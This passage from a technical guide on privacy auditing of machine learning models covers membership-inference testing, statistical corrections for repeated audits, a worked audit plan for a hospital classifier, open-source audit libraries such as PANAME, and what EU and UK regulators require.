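Repeated audits also make false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a privacy violation, 12 independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error limit among all the planned tests. With only a few audits, this weakens each result slightly. In the one-run audit described earlier, 90 correct guesses out of 100 proved that ε was at least about 1.6, at 95% confidence. If that audit were one of 12, each with an error limit of 0.42%, the same result would prove an ε of at least about 1.4. With 100 planned tests, however, an ordinary test of a single average needs nearly three times as many samples to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same violation.

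This correction also ignores evidence that builds up over time. *Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time* (Askin, Kutta and Dette, 2025) instead combines the results of many small tests. At each step, the auditor runs the procedure 750 times on each of two datasets that differ in one record and counts how often the output falls in a set chosen beforehand. If the claimed ε is correct, the probability of landing in that set for the first dataset, minus e^ε times the probability for the second, is at most zero. The auditor estimates this difference and divides it by its standard error to get a score.

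The monitor then adds up the latest score, the latest two, the latest three and so on, and gives each total a weight that depends on its length. It raises an alarm if the largest weighted total passes a threshold. Using totals of different lengths lets the monitor catch a serious new fault quickly and also detect a small fault that no single test would find. For example, a score of 1.5 is unremarkable, but 16 of them add up to 24, which is six times the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. The threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period to about 5%.

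Askin and colleagues simulated 100 steps and changed the procedure at step 50. The monitor eventually detected all six harmful changes in every run, and it detected serious faults faster than subtle ones. False alarms stayed below 5%, including after two harmless changes. Earlier methods had used between 500,000 and 10.7 million samples for a single audit.

These tests used simple procedures, such as adding noise to a sum, which a computer can run thousands of times in moments. Doing the same for a neural network would mean training 1,500 models at every step. The results also depend on choosing a revealing set of outputs. In one test, the auditor detected hardly anything with a badly chosen set, but still found the fault by monitoring four sets together with an error limit of 1.25% each. The method also needs a claimed ε to check, and most models do not have one.

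For now, this kind of continuous monitoring is practical for the software that adds the noise and for published statistics. A developer auditing whole neural networks will probably have to plan fewer tests and divide the error limit among them.

### When to audit again

The evidence supports auditing again when the weights, the available versions or the known attacks change, rather than on fixed dates. If none of these has changed, another audit is unlikely to reveal much.

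| Event | Why the old audit is not enough | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| An update adds records | Attackers can compare the old and new versions | Both versions together, with canaries in the update |
| The developer deletes records | The comparison may reveal who left, and others may become more exposed | Deleted records on both versions, and remaining members on the new one |
| The model's size or training method changes | Any member's exposure may change | The new model, with a full audit |
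| The training data change substantially | The model may memorise unfamiliar records, and the old reference models may not match | The new model, with new reference models and non-members |
| A stronger attack appears | The old attack may have missed leakage | The unchanged model, with the new attack |
| A quick estimate rises sharply | The new version may leak more than the last | The new version, with a full audit |

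Even if a quick estimate stays low, a developer should not skip any of the other audits in the table, because the estimate may miss exposed individuals and does not account for comparisons between versions. For small daily updates, the developer could test pairs of versions on a sample of days and save full audits for larger changes.

The case for auditing updates rests mainly on what attackers can gain from them. Jagielski, Michel and Fu and their colleagues show that several versions of a model can reveal more than a single version, but they do not measure how much harm repeated audits would prevent. To find out, researchers could follow a realistic model through a year of updates and deletions and run a full audit on every version and neighbouring pair. They could then compare three policies that require less computation: a single audit at launch, audits after the events in the table,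 and audits on fixed dates. For each policy, they could measure how many exposed people it missed, how long it took to find the others, how many false alarms it raised, and how much computation it used.

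## How to design an audit when no attack is best everywhere

An auditor who cannot know which attack will work best should design the audit before attacking the target model, because choices made after seeing the scores can bias the result upward or downward.

1. State the question and the attacker. To learn what an insurer could find out by querying the model, the auditor should set thresholds without the true membership labels and assume that members are rare. To learn how much the model could leak at worst, the auditor should use the labels and all the access available.
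2. Choose the measure from the cost of errors. If the main harm is exposing a few people with near certainty, measure TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or below. If missing a member costs more, measure how many non-members the attack rules out while catching nearly all members. To test a claimed privacy guarantee, calculate a lower bound on ε.
3. Pick attacks that use different signals, such as modified entropy, RMIA and the loss trajectory attack. Attack R adds less to LiRA, but it can reuse the same reference models.
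4. Make one attack as strong as the budget allows, and match its reference models to the target's data and training. With 16 models or fewer, RMIA or the version of LiRA with a shared variance is the safer choice. With 64 or more, ordinary LiRA is.
5. Test the most exposed records separately. Use canaries that suit the training method, along with real records that are rare or badly predicted.
6. Repeat the attacks with several random seeds, and decide beforehand how to combine the runs. Reporting only the best seed inflates the result.
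7. Report the uncertainty. One false alarm among 1,000 non-members gives a measured FPR of 0.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.56%. With 20 false alarms among 20,000 non-members, the range is 0.06% to 0.15%.

### Choosing among attacks without inflating the result

Running several attacks creates a selection problem, because reporting only the best one can make a safe model look slightly leaky. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of 2,000 records goes into the training data, and an auditor then tests ten attacks on those records. If the model leaks nothing, each attack should get about 1,000 guesses right. But the best of ten independent attacks will get about 1,034 right on average, or 51.7%.

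The table shows how many correct guesses the auditor needs to conclude that the model leaks, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. The second row shows what happens if the auditor ignores the selection problem.

| Method | Records measured | Correct guesses needed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, chosen in advance | 2,000 | 1,038 (51.9%) | 5% |
| Best of ten, no correction | 2,000 | 1,038 (51.9%) | 38% if the attacks are independent |
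| Choose on half the records, measure on the rest | 1,000 | 527 (52.7%) | 5% |
| Test all ten, with 0.5% allowed for each | 2,000 | 1,059 (53.0%) | At most 5% |

In the third row, the auditor runs all ten attacks on 1,000 records, then measures the best one on the other 1,000. The auditor did not use those records to choose the attack, so the score is not inflated.

In the fourth row, the auditor splits the 5% error allowance equally among the ten attacks, so each has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however similar the attacks are. The highest raw score is still an inflated estimate of how well that attack works, so the auditor should report the attack's lower confidence limit, calculated at 99.5% instead of 95%.

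Splitting the allowance can detect a leak more often than splitting the records. Suppose one of the ten attacks is right 54% of the time and the others are useless. Testing all ten at 0.5% each would detect the leak about 83% of the time. Splitting the records would detect it about 66% of the time, because the auditor sometimes picks a useless attack and has only half as many records for the final measurement.

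Choosing the attack on a reference model is better still, because it leaves all 2,000 records for the target. The right attack would then pass the test 97% of the time. The best attack on the reference model may not be the best on the target, but a wrong choice would only make the audit less sensitive.

Every variation the auditor tries counts as a test. Ten attacks with 20 thresholds each make 200 tests, so splitting a 5% overall error rate evenly leaves 0.025% for each. Trying several kinds of canary or several groups of patients adds more tests. When there are too many variations to count, choosing among them on separate records or a reference model is easier to defend.

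### A plan for a hospital classifier

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier to predict which cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, and wants to let other hospitals query it. It had usable records for 40,000 patients and trained on a random 20,000, so the other 20,000 can serve as non-members. The hospital split the data by patient so that no one's scans are in both groups. Training the model takes two hours on one GPU, and so does one run of the loss trajectory attack.

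The attacker has a person's medical record and can see the model's probabilities. Learning that the record was in the training data would reveal that the person has cancer, so the hospital measures the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which allows 20 false alarms. It sets thresholds using the true membership labels to measure the worst case.

| | Small budget: 30 hours | Large budget: 540 hours |
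|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 8 (16 hours) | 256 (512 hours) |
| Attacks | Modified entropy, RMIA, loss trajectory | The same three, LiRA and Attack R |
| Error allowance for each attack | 1.7% | 1% |
| Canaries | 600 mislabelled records, about half of them used to train one extra copy of the model (2 hours) | 600 mislabelled records, each used to train a random half of the reference models |
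| Runs of the loss trajectory attack | 3 (6 hours) | 6 (12 hours) |
| Risk to individual patients | Not measured | An AUC for every patient |

Suppose the hospital has a small budget and runs RMIA, which flags 400 members and 20 non-members. Guessing would have flagged about 20 members, so the model clearly leaks. The TPR is 2%, and if one in 100 of the people an attacker checks is a member, 17% of those flagged will be members. The hospital has enough evidence to change the training before giving anyone access.

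If RMIA flags only 25 members, the result is consistent with guessing, and the hospital should check whether the attack also flags the canaries. If it flags most of them, typical patients are probably not very exposed to these three attacks. If it misses the canaries too, the low score is little evidence that patients are safe, and the hospital can use its remaining hours to train a copy for much longer and attack that copy.

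A small audit can't show that every patient is safe. With eight reference models, about four will have been trained on any given patient. Even if the model leaks nothing, those four will all score higher than the other four by chance for one patient in 70. About 570 of the 40,000 patients would look perfectly exposed for this reason, and the hospital could not tell them from patients who really are exposed.

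If the hospital has the budget for 256 reference models, luck alone would rarely give any of the 40,000 patients an AUC above 0.67, so a patient with an AUC of 0.95 is really exposed. The hospital also runs all five attacks on the deployed model, because it may have memorised somewhat different people than the reference models did.

If the large audit finds no exposed patients and detects the canaries, the hospital has good evidence that known attacks on the model's probabilities reveal little about membership. A better attack, or one that uses the model's weights, might still expose patients.

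Both plans depend on the 20,000 patients the hospital left out of training. If it had trained on everyone, it would need substitutes, such as the synthetic non-members that Kazmi and colleagues generate, and would have less reason to trust the results.

### What to disclose

A negative result is useful only if readers can judge how likely the audit was to find leakage. The auditor should disclose:

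- the version of the model, the access the attacks had and the attacker's assumed knowledge
- how they chose the members and non-members, and how well a blind attack can separate them
- every attack, setting and seed they tried, including those that failed, and how they chose which to report
- the number of reference models, and any differences from the target in data or training
- the counts behind each rate, with confidence intervals and any correction for multiple tests
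- the results on canaries, or on another model where leakage was certain
- the results for the most exposed records and for small groups
- the kinds of attack they left out
- the smallest leakage the audit would probably have detected.

The full list of attacks matters because an auditor can choose the weakest attack to get a clean result or the strongest to get a dramatic one.

The last item depends heavily on the number of records. With 20,000 members and 20,000 non-members, an attack with a TPR of about 0.2% at an FPR of 0.1% has an 80% chance of being distinguished from guessing. With 1,000 of each, the TPR would have to be about 0.9% for the same chance. The smaller audit could therefore miss an attack that identifies several times as many members as guessing does.

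### Software

Auditors can use an existing library instead of writing the attacks themselves. The newest is PANAME, developed by the French data protection authority CNIL, the research institute Inria, the digital regulation unit PEReN and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. They published the first version on 7 December 2026, according to *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026). Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about 30 volunteer companies had tried it beforehand. The library handles connecting to the model, setting up the dataset, running the attacks, calculating the risk and producing a report. Its makers warn that a negative result cannot definitively rule out leakage.

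PANAME also includes two kinds of attack that try to reveal more than membership. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteer testers, describes both. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record, such as age, sex and postcode, and wants a missing value, such as income. The attacker tries several incomes and looks for the one that makes the model most confident. In reconstruction, the attacker starts from random noise and changes it step by step to raise the model's confidence that it shows a particular person, which may produce a blurred but recognisable face.

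Meta's PrivacyGuard, which Melis and colleagues describe, has a similar range of attacks and also estimates ε from their results. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists ML Privacy Meter as an aid to data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires when processing is likely to put people at high risk. UK researchers developed SACRO-ML for secure data facilities, where staff check a model before researchers can take it out. Version 2.0.1 appeared in September on the Python package index, PyPI (2026).

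| Tool | Attacks covered | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| PANAME | Membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction | Black-box or white-box access, with ready-made connections for OpenAI-style interfaces, language models in the GGUF file format and PyTorch classifiers |
| PrivacyGuard | Membership inference (including LiRA and RMIA), extraction, reconstruction | The model's outputs, plus reference models for LiRA and RMIA |
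| ML Privacy Meter | Membership inference (including RMIA) | The model's outputs on known members and non-members, plus reference models for RMIA |
| SACRO-ML | Membership inference (including LiRA), attribute inference | The trained model with its training and test data |

For the hospital, PrivacyGuard covers the two main attacks that need reference models, and PANAME or SACRO-ML could add attribute inference. A library's "membership inference" attack may be anything from a confidence threshold to LiRA, so the auditor should check whether it adjusts for each record's difficulty.

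Software doesn't remove the need for computation either. CNIL asked PANAME's volunteers whether they could supply shadow models and, if not, what prevented them.

An audit also creates sensitive material, including reference models trained on patients' records and a list of the most exposed patients. CNIL told volunteers to work in a secure environment, restrict access to authorised staff, keep a record of what they did, and not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

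### What regulators ask

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data but not anonymous data. If a developer can show that a model is anonymous, the law no longer applies to the model itself, although it still applies to the data used in training.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advises national authorities on how to judge claims that a model is anonymous. It says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about people may remain in its parameters. A developer has to show that, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant.

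The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on cost, time, the available technology and any other information an attacker may have. A model on a public website may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use.

The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks to test, along with attribute inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. It adds that passing tests against widely known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. Authorities should also look at how the developer selected the data, limited overfitting and used techniques such as differential privacy. They should check who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the documents do not show that the measures were effective, the authority may conclude that the developer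 has failed its legal duty to demonstrate compliance.

More detailed rules may follow from the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July. The draft updates the 2014 advice that Opinion 28/2024 relies on, and the consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its anonymisation guidance in March 2025. As Cuthbert explains, the chance of identifying someone must be "sufficiently remote", but not necessarily zero. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells organisations to disregard purely hypothetical risks and to consider who might want the data, including hackers and rogue employees. It recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test of whether a determined and reasonably competent person could identify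 someone. It also calls for regular reviews.

Attack tests can show that a model fails these standards, but they cannot show on their own that it passes. If the hospital's own audit identifies cancer patients with near certainty through ordinary queries, a claim of anonymity would be very hard to defend. A low average is not enough to support that claim because the EDPB's requirement covers every person, and the hospital's small audit could not support it either.

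The large audit would be much more useful, because neither regulator demands proof against every conceivable attack. In published slides, Criteo AI Lab (2025) suggests that known membership inference attacks may be sufficient for a "best effort" assessment under the GDPR, although stronger attacks could exist. The lab also argues that if nobody can infer membership, every other privacy attack must fail. That follows only if the best possible membership attack fails, and an auditor runs only a few attacks, so the hospital would still need to test attribute inference and reconstruction.

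Even then, the authority would have to judge whether the remaining risk is insignificant, and the EDPB gives no TPR or ε below which it counts as insignificant. The hospital would have a better case if it also trained with differential privacy, restricted who could query the model and kept the weights private. Free attack libraries may raise the standard over time, because they make it easier for outsiders to run attacks that once required a research team.
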